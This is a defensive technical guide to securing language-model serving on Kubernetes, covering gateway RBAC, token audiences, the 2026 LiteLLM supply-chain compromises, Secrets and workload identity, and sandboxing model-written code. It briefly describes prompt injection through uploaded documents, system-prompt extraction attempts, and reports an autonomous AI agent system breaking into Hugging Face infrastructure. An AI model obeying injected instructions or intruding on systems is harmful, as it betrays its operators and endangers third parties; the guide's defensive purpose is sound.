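This Role permits calls to "chat", and the binding gives it to the chatbot:

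```yaml
apiVersion: rbac.authorization.k8s.io/v1
kind: Role
metadata:
  name: call-chat
  namespace: llm
rules:
- apiGroups: ["serving.kserve.io"]
  resources: ["llminferenceservices"]
  resourceNames: ["chat"]
  verbs: ["get"]
---
apiVersion: rbac.authorization.k8s.io/v1
kind: RoleBinding
metadata:
  name: support-chatbot-calls-chat
  namespace: llm
subjects:
- kind: ServiceAccount
  name: support-chatbot
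  namespace: apps
roleRef:
  kind: Role
  name: call-chat
  apiGroup: rbac.authorization.k8s.io
```

Red Hat's instructions create the service account in the model's namespace, but the chatbot needs one in "apps" because a pod can use only the service accounts in its own namespace. The Role and the binding stay in "llm", as they did for Prometheus.

An administrator can then create a token that lasts one hour and use it to try both models. `oc` is OpenShift's version of `kubectl`, and both have the `create token` command.

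```
TOKEN=$(oc create token support-chatbot -n apps --duration=1h)

curl -i https://models.example.com/llm/chat/v1/models \
  -H "Authorization: Bearer $TOKEN"     # list of models
curl -i https://models.example.com/llm/contracts/v1/models \
  -H "Authorization: Bearer $TOKEN"     # error 403
curl -i https://models.example.com/llm/chat/v1/models

# error 401
```

If the second command returns a list of models, "kubectl auth can-i" shows whether the fault is in RBAC or in the proxy:

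```
kubectl auth can-i get \
  llminferenceservices.serving.kserve.io/contracts -n llm \
  --as=system:serviceaccount:apps:support-chatbot
```

A "yes" means that some other binding grants the permission. A "no" means that the gateway isn't enforcing the check.

Other bindings are a likely cause, because "get" is also the ordinary permission for reading an object. A dashboard that may read every object in "llm" can call every model there, and so can an engineer who only needs to see whether a model is running. Conversely, the chatbot can read the specification of "chat" through the Kubernetes API, including any password written into it. A proxy could avoid this overlap by checking for a special verb such as "call", since RBAC accepts verbs that Kubernetes doesn't use, but Red Hat's design uses "get".

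Developers who can create workloads in "apps" can use any service account there, including "support-chatbot". If the contract summariser's developers must not have access to "chat", the two applications need separate namespaces.

### Who the token is for

A service account token lists its intended recipients in a field called the audience. The API server has its own audience, often "https://kubernetes.default.svc", and rejects tokens that don't include it. According to Kubernetes' *TokenReview*, a proxy can list the audiences it accepts. If it lists none, the API server checks the token against its own audience.

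The "create token" command above doesn't specify an audience, so it produces a token for the API server. When the chatbot sends this token to the gateway, it gives the gateway a credential that also works on the Kubernetes API. Whoever controls the gateway can use the token to do anything the chatbot's account may do.

The damage would be small for "support-chatbot", because the account can only read one object and call one model. It would be much greater for an engineer who tests the model with her own login token, which OpenShift AI's gateway also accepts, according to Red Hat's *Process batch inference jobs with Distributed Inference with llm-d*. If she is a cluster administrator, an attacker in the gateway could use her token to take over the cluster. Engineers should therefore test with a token from an account that has no other rights.

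A separate audience removes this danger. The chatbot's pod can request a suitable token in its specification:

```yaml
spec:
  serviceAccountName: support-chatbot
  automountServiceAccountToken: false
  containers:
  - name: chatbot
    image: registry.example.com/chatbot@sha256:DIGEST
    volumeMounts:
    - name: model-token
      mountPath: /var/run/model
      readOnly: true
  volumes:
  - name: model-token
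    projected:
      sources:
      - serviceAccountToken:
          path: token
          audience: model-gateway
          expirationSeconds: 3600
```

If an attacker steals this token from the gateway and presents it to the API server, the API server rejects it. But if an administrator adds "model-gateway" to the API server's list of audiences, perhaps to get rid of an error message, the stolen token would work on the API server too. It would also work at a second gateway that accepts the same audience, so each gateway should have its own audience.

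The gateway must also be configured to expect "model-gateway". OpenShift AI generates the gateway's access policy and may undo a manual change to it, so an administrator should test whether the setting lasts.

A Red Hat bug report describes clusters where users with valid tokens couldn't log in to the Open Data Hub dashboard because the API server used a different audience from the one Open Data Hub assumed. Leaving the audience list empty didn't help, because Authorino then filled in the host name from the request. The suggested workaround was to look up the API server's actual audience and configure that. This restores access, but the dashboard still receives tokens that work on the Kubernetes API.

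A proxy can also make the opposite mistake and accept a token that was not meant for it. According to Kubernetes, a program that specifies an audience should check that the TokenReview response includes it. A response that reports success but lists no audience means only that the token is valid for the API server.

### How long access lasts

The kubelet normally replaces the token in the chatbot's pod after 80% of the token's lifetime, which is 48 minutes for a one-hour token. The chatbot has to reread the token file, or its calls will start to fail after an hour.

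An administrator can cut off access earlier in several ways:

- **Deleting the RoleBinding** stops the chatbot from calling "chat" as soon as any cached answers expire. The token still identifies the chatbot, but the SubjectAccessReview returns "no".
- **Deleting the pod** invalidates the token that the kubelet put there. A token from the "create token" command isn't tied to a pod by default, so it keeps working.
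- **Deleting the service account** invalidates all its tokens. If the RoleBinding remains and somebody later creates an account with the same name, the new account can call the model, because RBAC matches names.

These last two methods work only if the proxy checks each token with the API server. Some proxies instead check the signature and expiry time themselves, so they would accept the token until it expires.

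The audit log may help to trace a stolen token. According to CNCF (2025), the foundation that hosts Kubernetes, the features that give each token a unique ID and record its node have been stable since Kubernetes 1.33.

### Shared keys and gateway keys

vLLM's own key can't distinguish the chatbot from the contract summariser. Both send the same key, so the operator can't tell from it who asked what, or block one without changing the key for everyone. The key also leaves some paths open.

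A gateway can issue a different key to each caller. OpenShift AI 3.4 and later can do this with a feature called Models-as-a-Service. According to Red Hat, administrators can limit how long the keys last and use separate objects to set which groups may call a model and how much they may use it. A caller outside the cluster needs only the key and a network route to the gateway. But the key is a password that lasts longer than a one-hour token, and somebody has to deliver it to the application and replace it when it expires.

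### Callers outside the cluster

Service account tokens are awkward for a program outside the cluster because no kubelet renews them there. Somebody has to regularly run `kubectl create token` and send the program the new token, or give the program access to the API server so it can request tokens itself.

Red Hat's alternative is a token from an identity provider that supports OpenID Connect (OIDC), a standard for logging in through a separate service. Many companies already have such a provider for their employees. An outside program logs in to the provider, gets a token and presents it to the gateway. If an employee leaves, the company disables one account, although a token already issued may work until it expires.

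Intel's *Accessing Models* describes a platform where administrators can choose between the two kinds of credential. By default, callers present a token from Keycloak, an open-source identity provider, and the gateway validates it. The alternative is a key from LiteLLM, a proxy for language models. The requests differ only in the host name and the credential.

### Pod certificates

A caller that authenticates with a service account token, OIDC token or API key must send the credential itself, so a dishonest recipient can copy and reuse it. Mutual TLS avoids this because the caller and the server each hold a certificate and a matching private key, and each proves that it has its key without sending it.

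Kubernetes made pod certificates stable in version 1.37, which came out on August 26, 2026, according to Last Week In Kubernetes Development's *Week Ending August 23, 2026* (2026). Kubernetes describes how a pod gets one:

1. The chatbot's specification requests a certificate from a particular signer, a program that issues certificates.
2. The kubelet on the chatbot's node generates a private key and sends a PodCertificateRequest to the API server. The API server prevents a node from requesting certificates for pods that run elsewhere.
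3. The signer decides whether to issue the certificate and sets the time when the kubelet should begin to renew it.
4. The kubelet writes the key and certificate to the pod's files before the chatbot starts, and replaces them later. The chatbot has to load the new files.

Kubernetes doesn't yet include a signer, so an administrator has to install one. Tinycert is an example signer, but its author warns that it isn't a full production solution. Future built-in signers will limit certificates to 24 hours, while other signers may issue them for up to 91 days.

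Few OpenShift AI clusters are likely to have the feature yet. Red Hat's *Deploy and manage Models-as-a-Service* accepts OpenShift 4.19.9, which uses Kubernetes 1.32.

A certificate only identifies the caller, so the proxy still needs a SubjectAccessReview or its own list to decide which model the caller may use. The proxy must also read the caller's name from the field where the certificate stores it. kube-rbac-proxy, a small open-source proxy that performs these checks, reads the name from the "CommonName" field. Tinycert can issue certificates in the SPIFFE format, which stores the namespace and service account in another field, so the two may not work together without changes.

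| Method | Whom the gateway or server can tell apart | How to revoke one caller's access | What an outside caller needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM's key | Nobody | Change the key for all callers | The shared key |
| Gateway API keys | Each key | Delete the key | Its own key |
| Service account tokens | Each service account | Delete the RoleBinding | A regular supply of new tokens |
| OIDC tokens | Each account at the provider | Remove its permission or disable the account | An account at the provider |
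| Pod certificates | Each pod or service account, depending on the signer | Remove its permission at the proxy | A certificate from another source |

For the chatbot and the contract summariser, service account tokens with their own audience are the best choice at present, because Kubernetes supplies and renews them and the company doesn't have to run a signer. OIDC suits people and programs outside the cluster.

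### Ways around the check

Both reviews happen at the gateway, so without the ingress policy on "llm" a compromised chatbot could use "contracts" without any token.

The proxy can also run inside the vLLM pod. *kube-rbac-proxy* (2026) describes this as its intended use, with the proxy as a second container that accepts all incoming requests. If vLLM listens only on the pod's local address, other pods can reach it only through the proxy, even if the network plugin doesn't enforce policies. The kubelet's health checks then have to go through the proxy too, and the option "--ignore-paths" can let /health pass without a token. That option can't be combined with "--allow-paths", which would restrict callers to a list of paths, so the gateway would still have to filter paths.

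kube-rbac-proxy's documentation calls it alpha software and advises against using it with service account tokens outside a cluster's infrastructure, because the program that receives a token can impersonate the caller. Giving tokens a dedicated audience reduces this risk, but kube-rbac-proxy doesn't require one by default. Anyone allowed to forward ports to the pod can still connect directly to vLLM's local address.

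Attackers can also redirect callers before they reach the real gateway rules. Red Hat's *How to verify and secure configuration of OpenShift AI Gateway* warns about a setting in earlier OpenShift AI documentation and lists versions 3.3 and 3.4 as affected. The setting let any namespace attach an HTTPRoute, an object that directs web traffic, to the gateway's host name. A user with ordinary rights in one namespace could divert requests for a model to their own program and collect the keys, prompts and answers without the model's users seeing an error.

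RBAC on the model object doesn't prevent this, because the attacker never calls the model. The gateway's configuration has to name the namespaces that may attach routes:

```yaml
allowedRoutes:
  namespaces:
    from: Selector
    selector:
      matchLabels:
        kubernetes.io/metadata.name: llm
```

The developers' role in the example cluster doesn't cover HTTPRoutes, so they couldn't have created the false route. A Kubernetes role that covers every kind of object in a namespace would let them create one.

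Programs behind the gateway may also trust information that the gateway adds to requests. OpenShift AI's batch service, which processes large sets of prompts in the background, separates users' jobs and files by a user name in a request header. The gateway writes that name after checking the token. A pod that could reach the batch service directly could presumably put any name in the header and read another user's files, so the service needs an ingress policy, as vLLM does.

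### Limits on use and content

A SubjectAccessReview checks whether a caller has permission, regardless of how many requests it has made, how much text it sends or how long the model's answers are. A chatbot with permission to call "chat" can therefore occupy the GPU all day.

Models-as-a-Service adds quotas through a MaaSSubscription object, which sets how many language tokens a group may use on each model in a given period. For models that run directly on vLLM, Red Hat still lists these controls as a technology preview.

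RBAC also can't filter requests by prompt content. If the chatbot may call "chat", the API server authorizes both a customer's question about an invoice and an attempt to extract the system prompt. Blocking such attempts requires a filter that inspects the text, either in the gateway or in the application.

The permission also applies to the whole model object. If the vLLM server behind "chat" offers several adapters, callers usually choose one in the request body, which a path-based check doesn't examine. An adapter that only some applications may use needs its own model object or an additional rule at the gateway.

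## LiteLLM: protecting the credentials around a model

KServe's gateway checks tokens that prove who is calling a model. Gateways and model servers also hold credentials, and an attacker who copies one can often use it from outside the cluster, where network policies have no effect. LiteLLM is an open-source gateway through which applications reach models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other providers. Each application gets a LiteLLM key, and only LiteLLM holds the providers' keys. This leaves fewer copies of the providers' keys to protect, but anyone who breaks into LiteLLM gets all of those keys. In 2026, attackers twice planted malware in LiteLLM's releases.

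Suppose the company in the example installs LiteLLM in its two gateway pods so that the support chatbot can use commercial models as well as vLLM. These pods now hold vLLM's key, keys for two outside providers, and the password for LiteLLM's database.

### The compromise of March 2026

On March 24, 2026, attackers published versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 of LiteLLM on PyPI, the public registry for Python packages. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), they bypassed the project's release process and uploaded the packages directly. The maintainers believe the attack began with Trivy, a vulnerability scanner they used in their release checks. Attackers had compromised Trivy five days earlier. OSV's *PYSEC 2026 2* (2026) also attributes the attack to an access token exposed through Trivy.

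Version 1.82.7 ran the malware when a program loaded LiteLLM's proxy module. Version 1.82.8 also ran it whenever Python started, even if nothing used LiteLLM. Trend Micro's *Your AI Gateway Was a Backdoor* describes three stages:

1. **Collecting credentials.** The malware copied environment variables, SSH keys, cloud credentials, database passwords and model providers' keys. If it found a service account token, it asked the API server for the Secrets in every namespace. It also used any AWS credentials it found to read AWS Secrets Manager, Amazon's store for passwords and keys. It then encrypted everything and uploaded it to the attackers.
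2. **Spreading through Kubernetes.** It listed the cluster's nodes and tried to create a privileged pod on each one, in the "kube-system" namespace, with the node's disk mounted.
3. **Leaving a backdoor.** It installed a service that contacted the attackers' server about every 50 minutes and ran whatever program the server offered. The privileged pods installed the same service on the nodes.

A bug in version 1.82.8 exposed the attack by starting so many processes that machines ran out of memory. A researcher investigated and found the malware. Without the bug, the malware might have run unnoticed for days or weeks.

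The maintainers say the packages were available for about 40 minutes, while Trend Micro says PyPI quarantined them after about three hours. The longer estimate is safer to plan with, because the maintainers tell anyone who installed LiteLLM before 16:00 UTC that day without pinning its version to check for the malware. Their official container image was unaffected because it used pinned dependencies.

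In August, the security company Hudson Rock analysed a 153 GB archive of data stolen in the attack and linked it to 2,488 corporate domains, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026). These links show that the theft reached far beyond LiteLLM's own developers, though a link to a domain doesn't prove that the attackers entered that company's systems.

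### The second compromise and other flaws

The official image offered no such protection on October 21, when attackers used LiteLLM's own release pipeline to publish version 1.107.0. The malicious package stayed on PyPI for less than two hours, and container images with common tags such as "latest" contained the malware for about two and a half hours.

After March, the maintainers had started signing their images and restricted publishing to an account tied to one office laptop. IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM* reports that they had temporarily widened release rights that week so that two engineers could release fixes daily. The attackers had the GitHub tokens of three developers, including one who could turn off the repository's protections. A signature check would not have caught the malicious release, because the pipeline had signed it.

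The maintainers believe the tokens came from the logs of their internal LiteLLM server, which was open to the internet. Claude Code, a programming assistant, sometimes included a user's GitHub token in text that passed through the server, and the server logged it. A gateway's logs can therefore need as much protection as its keys. LiteLLM (2026) also describes an earlier bug that could copy callers' API keys into logs and monitoring data.

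An image pinned by its digest would have kept the company on its old version in both attacks. Waiting a few days before adopting a new release would also have helped, since both malicious releases disappeared within hours. But applying the same delay to security updates is risky, because an attacker tried to exploit the LMDeploy flaw within 13 hours of its wider publication. An administrator should therefore review urgent fixes separately and delay only routine releases.

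LiteLLM needed several urgent fixes in 2026. Researchers and the US cybersecurity agency CISA drew attention to these flaws between June and October:

| Flaw | Who could exploit it | What an attacker could do |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-42271 | Anyone with a LiteLLM key | Run commands on the server |
| CVE-2026-48710 | Anyone who could reach certain installations | Use management functions without logging in |
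| CVE-2026-47101, CVE-2026-47102 and CVE-2026-40217, combined | An ordinary user | Become an administrator and run code |
| CVE-2026-59822 | Anyone who could reach certain installations | Open a session with an invented token |
| CVE-2026-59821 | A user who had logged in | Run code as root |
| CVE-2026-35029 | Any user | Change the gateway's configuration |
| CVE-2026-59823 | Any user | Redirect requests and capture providers' keys |

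CISA confirmed attacks that used CVE-2026-42271, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM vulnerability under active attack, CISA warns (CVE-2026-42271)*. Researchers at Horizon3.ai showed that CVE-2026-48710, a flaw in LiteLLM's underlying web framework, Starlette, removed the need for a key. Nobody had confirmed that attackers were combining the two flaws. In September, CISA added flaws in both LiteLLM and Starlette to its list of exploited vulnerabilities, according to eSecurity Planet's *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure* (2026).

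Obsidian Security's *Breaking LiteLLM* rates the combination of three flaws it describes 9.9 out of 10. The security company Check Point described the last two flaws in the table in October, and Infosecurity Magazine mentions no attacks using them. The magazine gives 1.83.9 as the version that fixes both, but LiteLLM (2026) lists the fix for CVE-2026-35029 under version 1.83.0, so some operators had that fix months before Check Point published.

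Many gateways are also easy to reach. *Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026) describes a scan of about 3,000 LiteLLM servers on the internet. Nearly one in ten accepted a default administrator key or required no authentication. An ingress policy on "gateway" that admits only pods from "apps" would stop outsiders from reaching the company's LiteLLM. It would not stop the compromised chatbot, which is a permitted caller and has a key, so the operator still has to install the fixes.

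### What a Secret protects

Kubernetes normally delivers credentials to pods through Secrets. A Secret looks encrypted in a manifest, but its values are only in base64, an encoding that represents any data as plain letters, digits and a few symbols. Anyone can reverse it without a key:

```
echo ZXhhbXBsZS1rZXk= | base64 -d     # example-key
```

A Secret's manifest therefore doesn't belong in a Git repository, even a private one, unless a separate tool has encrypted it first.

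By default, the API server also stores Secrets unencrypted in etcd, the cluster's database. An administrator can turn on encryption at rest, so that someone who steals a copy of the database can't read them. If the encryption key is in a file on the API server's machine, an attacker who takes over that machine gets both the data and the key. An external key service keeps the main key elsewhere:

1. The API server encrypts the Secret with a data key.
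2. The key service encrypts the data key with a main key that never leaves the service.
3. The API server stores the encrypted Secret and the encrypted data key in etcd.
4. To read the Secret later, the API server needs the key service to decrypt the data key, unless it still has that key in memory.

Turning on encryption affects only new writes. This command rewrites the existing Secrets so that the API server encrypts them too:

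```
kubectl get secrets -A -o json | kubectl replace -f -
```

Encryption at rest would not have hindered the March malware. The API server decrypts a Secret for anyone with permission to read it, so a program holding a token with that permission receives the decrypted value.

### Who can read a Secret

RBAC decides who can read Secrets through the API server, and the verb "list" is broader than it looks. An administrator might grant "list" without "get" so that a dashboard can show which Secrets exist. But the API server's answer to a list request can include every Secret's full contents, and RBAC has no permission for listing names alone. The verb "watch" exposes the contents too. A program that needs one Secret should get only "get", limited to that Secret's name:

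```yaml
rules:
- apiGroups: [""]
  resources: ["secrets"]
  resourceNames: ["vllm-api-key"]
  verbs: ["get"]
```

Most pods don't even need this rule, because the kubelet fetches the Secrets named in a pod's specification. Kubernetes doesn't check whether the person who wrote the specification is allowed to read those Secrets, so anyone who can create a pod in a namespace can mount any Secret there and print it.

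The model operator in the example cluster has no permission to read Secrets, but she can edit the vLLM Deployment and read its logs, so she could mount any Secret in the "llm" namespace and have the container write it to the log. The application developers could do the same in "apps". The providers' keys should therefore stay in "gateway", where neither group can create or change workloads.

The API server lets each kubelet read only the Secrets that pods on its own node use. But the malware could have reached the credentials of all 200 pods by placing a privileged pod on every node.

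### Environment variables and mounted files

A pod can receive a Secret as an environment variable or as a file:

| | Environment variable | Mounted file |
|---|---|---|
| After the Secret changes | Keeps the old value until the container restarts | Usually updates within a few minutes |
| Other programs the container starts | Normally inherit it | Have to open the file |
| Accidental exposure | Crash reports and debugging pages may print it | Less likely |

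A file is usually better, especially for a credential that changes often. But the application has to reread the file to get the new value, and the file doesn't update if the pod mounts it with "subPath".

For example, the Job that downloads vLLM's weights could read its token for the model hub, such as Hugging Face, from a file:

```yaml
spec:
  automountServiceAccountToken: false
  containers:
  - name: download
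    image: registry.example.com/weight-loader@sha256:DIGEST
    env:
    - name: HF_TOKEN_PATH
      value: /var/run/hub/token
    volumeMounts:
    - name: hub-token
      mountPath: /var/run/hub
      readOnly: true
  volumes:
  - name: hub-token
    secret:
      secretName: model-hub-token
```

The variable contains only the path, so a crash report that lists the environment won't reveal the token.

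This choice mainly prevents accidents. The March malware copied the whole environment and searched the disk for files in well-known places. It might have missed a file with an unusual path, but an attacker using the backdoor could have found it later.

### The service account token

The token that Kubernetes mounts by default is in one of those well-known places. An administrator can turn off automatic mounting for every pod that uses a service account:

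```yaml
apiVersion: v1
kind: ServiceAccount
metadata:
  name: litellm
  namespace: gateway
automountServiceAccountToken: false
```

The same field in a pod's specification overrides this one. A developer could thus turn mounting back on for one pod, so it's worth checking the pods themselves. This command lists every pod with a token for the API server:

```
kubectl get pods -A -o json | jq -r '.items[]
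  | select(any(.spec.volumes[]?.projected.sources[]?;
      .serviceAccountToken != null and
      .serviceAccountToken.audience == null))
  | "\(.metadata.namespace)/\(.metadata.name)"'
```

In the example cluster, the list should include some system components and Prometheus, which uses the API server to find pods. It should not include vLLM or LiteLLM.

The kubelet renews automatically mounted tokens about once an hour, but some older programs read the token only once. To keep them working, the API server by default accepts these tokens for up to a year, so a thief can use a stolen one for much longer than an hour. Administrators can turn off this extension by setting "--service-account-extend-token-expiration" to false on the API server, but should first find programs that don't reread the token file. The extension doesn't apply to a token that a pod requests for another audience, such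 as the chatbot's token for the model gateway.

Each mounted token is bound to its pod, so replacing a compromised pod is the quickest way to cancel its token.

Some clusters still have an older kind of token that never expires and isn't bound to a pod. Kubernetes stores it in a Secret, so malware that could list Secrets would collect it along with everything else:

```
kubectl get secrets -A \
  --field-selector type=kubernetes.io/service-account-token
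```

An administrator should delete any that no program uses, and move the remaining programs to short-lived tokens.

### What an inference pod holds

A vLLM pod often has four credentials, and it can do without most of them:

| Credential | Can the vLLM pod do without it? | How to narrow it | How to make it short-lived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-hub token | Yes, if a Job downloads the weights | Read access to one model | Usually by replacing it regularly |
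| Storage credential | Yes, if the weights are on a volume | Read access to one folder | Workload identity |
| vLLM's API key | Only if the operator relies on the network policy and the gateway | A separate key for each server | By replacing it regularly |
| Service account token | Yes | A service account with no extra rights | A token with its own audience |

The vLLM pod from the earlier examples therefore needs only its API key. This key doesn't protect every path, but it is easy to keep as a second barrier behind the network policy. The operator should supply it from a Secret instead of writing it into the pod's specification. Recent versions of vLLM accept several keys at once, so the operator can add a new key, update LiteLLM and then remove the old one.

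The loading Job still needs a credential for the model hub or storage. Keeping a copy of the model in the company's own storage removes the need for a hub token, and workload identity can replace the storage password.

LiteLLM needs its providers' keys, though it can reach models hosted by a cloud provider, such as those on Amazon Bedrock, with temporary cloud credentials instead. The company can give each provider account a spending limit and create separate keys for testing and production, so a stolen test key can't use up the production budget.

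### Workload identity

Workload identity lets a pod exchange a service account token for temporary cloud credentials, so nobody has to store a permanent cloud password in the cluster. On AWS, one version works like this:

1. The administrator creates an AWS role for the loading Job. She configures AWS to accept tokens from this cluster for that role, but only if they name the "weight-loader" service account in "llm".
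2. Kubernetes mounts a token for that service account with AWS as its audience.
3. The download program sends the token to AWS, which checks the signature, expiry time, audience and service account.
4. AWS returns credentials for the role, usually valid for an hour. The program requests new ones when it needs them.

The role's policy can limit the Job to reading one model:

```json
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
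  "Statement": [{
    "Effect": "Allow",
    "Action": "s3:GetObject",
    "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::example-models/chat/*"
  }]
}
```

If the administrator leaves the service account out of the first step, any pod in the cluster with a suitable token might be able to use the role.

The October compromise shows the value of short credential lifetimes. Help Net Security reports that Wiz saw attackers begin testing stolen AWS credentials about four and a half hours after the theft. One-hour credentials would have expired by then, but some of the credentials that a node gets from the metadata service would still have worked, because they often last about six hours.

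Short lifetimes don't help while the malware is running, because it can use the pod's identity just as the download program does. The role's narrow permissions matter more then. In the loading Job, the March malware could have obtained credentials for reading the model's weights, but AWS would have refused its requests to Secrets Manager. The attacker may also be able to exchange a stolen token after the pod is gone, because AWS checks the token's signature and expiry time but not whether the pod still exists.

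### External stores

Companies often keep passwords in an external store such as HashiCorp Vault or AWS Secrets Manager. Two common tools bring them into Kubernetes:

- **External Secrets Operator** copies each entry into an ordinary Kubernetes Secret. Applications don't have to change, but anyone who can list Secrets can still read the copy.
- **Secrets Store CSI Driver** mounts the entry directly as a file in the pod. It creates no Kubernetes Secret unless an administrator turns that on, and its volume type is among those that the restricted level permits.

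With the second tool, the March malware would have found no Secret to list, but it could still have read the file inside the LiteLLM pod. An external store mainly makes it easier to replace a credential and to see who has read it.

The secret store's permissions need as much care as RBAC. The malware tried to list and read everything in AWS Secrets Manager, so an identity that could read the whole store would have made the theft much worse. LiteLLM's identity should be able to read only LiteLLM's entries. External Secrets Operator usually has broad access to the store and the cluster's Secrets, so only administrators should have access to its namespace.

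### Why a strict level on "llm" would not have stopped the pods

The restricted level of the Pod Security Standards forbids privileged pods, but the levels set on "llm" and "gateway" had no effect on the pods in the malware's second stage. Pod Security Admission applies the level of the namespace where a pod is created, and the malware tried to create its pods in "kube-system".

An administrator can't simply label "kube-system" as restricted, because the network plugin and other system programs often run there with access to the node, and Kubernetes would reject any new pods created to replace theirs.

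RBAC does check each request to create a pod in "kube-system". According to Datadog's *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026), the malware could create its pods only if it found a usable service account token. In the example cluster, it would have failed at either of two points. Without a mounted token, the API server would not have recognised it as an identity with rights. With the default account's token but no extra permissions, the API server would have refused the request. These commands check the second point:

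```
kubectl auth can-i create pods -n kube-system \
  --as=system:serviceaccount:gateway:litellm     # no
kubectl auth can-i list secrets -A \
  --as=system:serviceaccount:gateway:litellm     # no
```

Some programs, such as those that install other software in the cluster, need broad rights. For these, the administrator can add a ValidatingAdmissionPolicy that stops service accounts from other namespaces from creating pods directly in "kube-system". An attacker could get around this rule by creating a DaemonSet, which makes a controller start a pod on every node. The programs that may create pods or DaemonSets therefore belong on a short list that the administrator reviews by hand.

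Withholding the token from pods also doesn't protect an engineer's laptop or a build server. The malware copied the files that kubectl uses to log in, so an attacker could later use any administrator credentials they contained.

### The controls against each stage

The following table assumes that the company had installed a malicious March version in its gateway pods, except in the first row, where the pinned image would have prevented this:

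| Control | Collecting credentials | Spreading through Kubernetes | Leaving a backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| An older image, pinned by digest | Prevented | Prevented | Prevented |
| Encryption at rest | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Secrets in files instead of variables | Little effect | No effect | No effect |
| Workload identity | Stolen cloud credentials expire | No effect | The backdoor could request new ones |
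| No service account token | Other namespaces' Secrets protected, LiteLLM's keys stolen | Prevented | Kept off the nodes |
| No right to read Secrets or create pods | The same | Prevented | Kept off the nodes |
| Restricted level on "llm" and "gateway" | Little effect | No effect | No effect on the nodes |
| Egress only to named sites and required pods | Upload blocked | Usually blocked | Contact with the attackers blocked |

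The backdoor would probably not have survived in the gateway pods, because it relied on systemd, the program that manages services on most Linux machines, and containers rarely run systemd. Anything it wrote would also have disappeared when Kubernetes replaced the pod, unless it was on a persistent volume. On a node, the backdoor would have started again after every reboot.

The last row requires a plugin that can filter by domain name. With a standard NetworkPolicy, LiteLLM would need port 443 open to the whole internet, as vLLM did for its downloads, and the malware could have uploaded its data. The rule should list exact names because the attackers' domains resembled those of LiteLLM and Checkmarx, a security company, and someone reading a list of destinations could easily have mistaken them for legitimate ones.

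### Replacing credentials after a break-in

None of these controls would have kept LiteLLM's own keys secret from malware inside LiteLLM. If the egress policy didn't block the upload, the company has to remove the backdoor and then replace the keys, because the attackers can copy any new keys created while it is still running.

The March attack may have spread because of a similar mistake. Aqua Security, which maintains Trivy, had started replacing its credentials after an earlier break-in, but did not replace them all at once. Less than three weeks later, attackers used credentials that still worked to publish the malicious version of Trivy. Aqua later said the attackers may have seen the new credentials.

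In the example cluster, the administrator would first stop the affected pods and replace any node where a suspicious privileged pod had run. Removing the package inside a running container is a poor substitute, because just starting Python could run the malware again. She would then revoke every credential the pods could reach, including any they could have fetched from an external store. Datadog advises starting with credentials that can publish code, control build systems, read shared secrets or create infrastructure. It also recommends searching the audit log for unusual reads of Secrets and for pods whose names begin with "node-setup-".

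In July 2026, an autonomous AI agent system broke into part of the production infrastructure of Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) lists these repairs:

- It closed the code-execution paths in its dataset processing.
- It removed the attacker's access from the affected clusters and rebuilt the compromised nodes.
- It revoked and replaced the affected credentials and tokens, and began replacing other secrets as a precaution.
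- It added guardrails and stricter admission controls to its clusters.
- It improved its alerts so that a serious warning reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

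## Agent Sandbox: confining code that the model writes

Agent Sandbox is a Kubernetes project for managing pods that run code written by a language model. Some applications ask a model to write a program and then execute it, so they run unfamiliar code on purpose, whereas the malware in LiteLLM ran because somebody installed it by mistake.

### From text to action

A model produces only text, which has an effect only when other software acts on it. If the model writes a script that would delete every file on a node, vLLM returns the script as text without running it.

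An inference server can open its own connections while it handles a request, as LMDeploy did when it downloaded images, but the server's developers wrote the code that does this. A tool is a separate program that takes part of the model's output as an instruction, such as to search the web or run a script. If the tool runs scripts, the model writes them, so anyone who can influence the prompt may be able to influence the script. For example, a document that a customer uploads might contain hidden instructions for the model, an attack known as prompt injection.

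The client application usually runs the tools, but vLLM can also connect a model to them if the operator sets "--tool-server". Setting it to "demo" provides a web browser and a Python interpreter from the separate gpt-oss package. vLLM's *Security* page warns that the interpreter runs the model's code in a Docker container without network isolation by default. The code may therefore reach the local network, the cloud's metadata service and internal services such as torch.distributed. The maintainers describe the interpreter as a reference implementation and suggest building a stricter sandbox for production.

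The demo also fits Kubernetes badly. To use a node's Docker service, the vLLM pod would normally need a hostPath volume, which the baseline level forbids. Docker would then start the interpreter outside Kubernetes' control, so no NetworkPolicy in "llm" would apply to it.

### The objects in Agent Sandbox

Google's *Unleashing autonomous AI agents* (2025) announced Agent Sandbox as a formal Kubernetes subproject in November 2025, and gave the execution of unverified generated code as the main reason for it. The project adds four kinds of object to a cluster:

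| Object | Purpose | Who should create it |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Runs one pod with a stable name and, if needed, its own storage | The controller |
| SandboxTemplate | Describes the pod and its network rules | An administrator |
| SandboxWarmPool | Keeps a number of sandboxes running in advance | An administrator |
| SandboxClaim | Requests one sandbox from a pool | The application |

People can also create a Sandbox directly, without a template. The project's example for agents that use Anthropic's models shows the life of a sandbox from a pool, as Agent Sandbox describes it:

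1. A program called the dispatcher finds a new task in Anthropic's work queue and creates a SandboxClaim.
2. The controller assigns a running sandbox to the claim.
3. The dispatcher sends the task's identifiers to the pod over HTTP. It can't put them in environment variables, because the pod started before anyone knew which task it would get.
4. A worker program in the pod runs the tools and returns the results.
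5. When the session goes idle, the worker exits. The controller deletes the sandbox, and the pool starts a replacement.

A claim can also have an expiry time, after which the controller deletes the sandbox even if its program is still running. Without an expiry time, an abandoned sandbox can keep running indefinitely.

### Runtime and network rules

Agent Sandbox relies on a runtime such as gVisor or Kata Containers to isolate code from the node's kernel, as its *Overview* explains. If the specification's `runtimeClassName` field is empty, the cluster's default runtime starts the pod, so creating a Sandbox object doesn't guarantee this isolation.

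The other defaults depend on how somebody creates the sandbox. Agent Sandbox's *Runtime API* lists those for templates:

| | From a template | Created directly |
|---|---|---|
| Service account token | Not mounted unless the template requests it | Mounted, as in any other pod |
| Incoming connections | Only from the project's router | From any pod |
| Outgoing connections | Public internet only | Anywhere |
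| Sandboxed runtime | Only if the template names one | Only if the specification names one |

The router is an optional proxy that forwards requests to the right sandbox. It helps callers outside the cluster because ordinary port forwarding doesn't work with gVisor or Kata, according to Agent Sandbox's *gVisor Isolation*.

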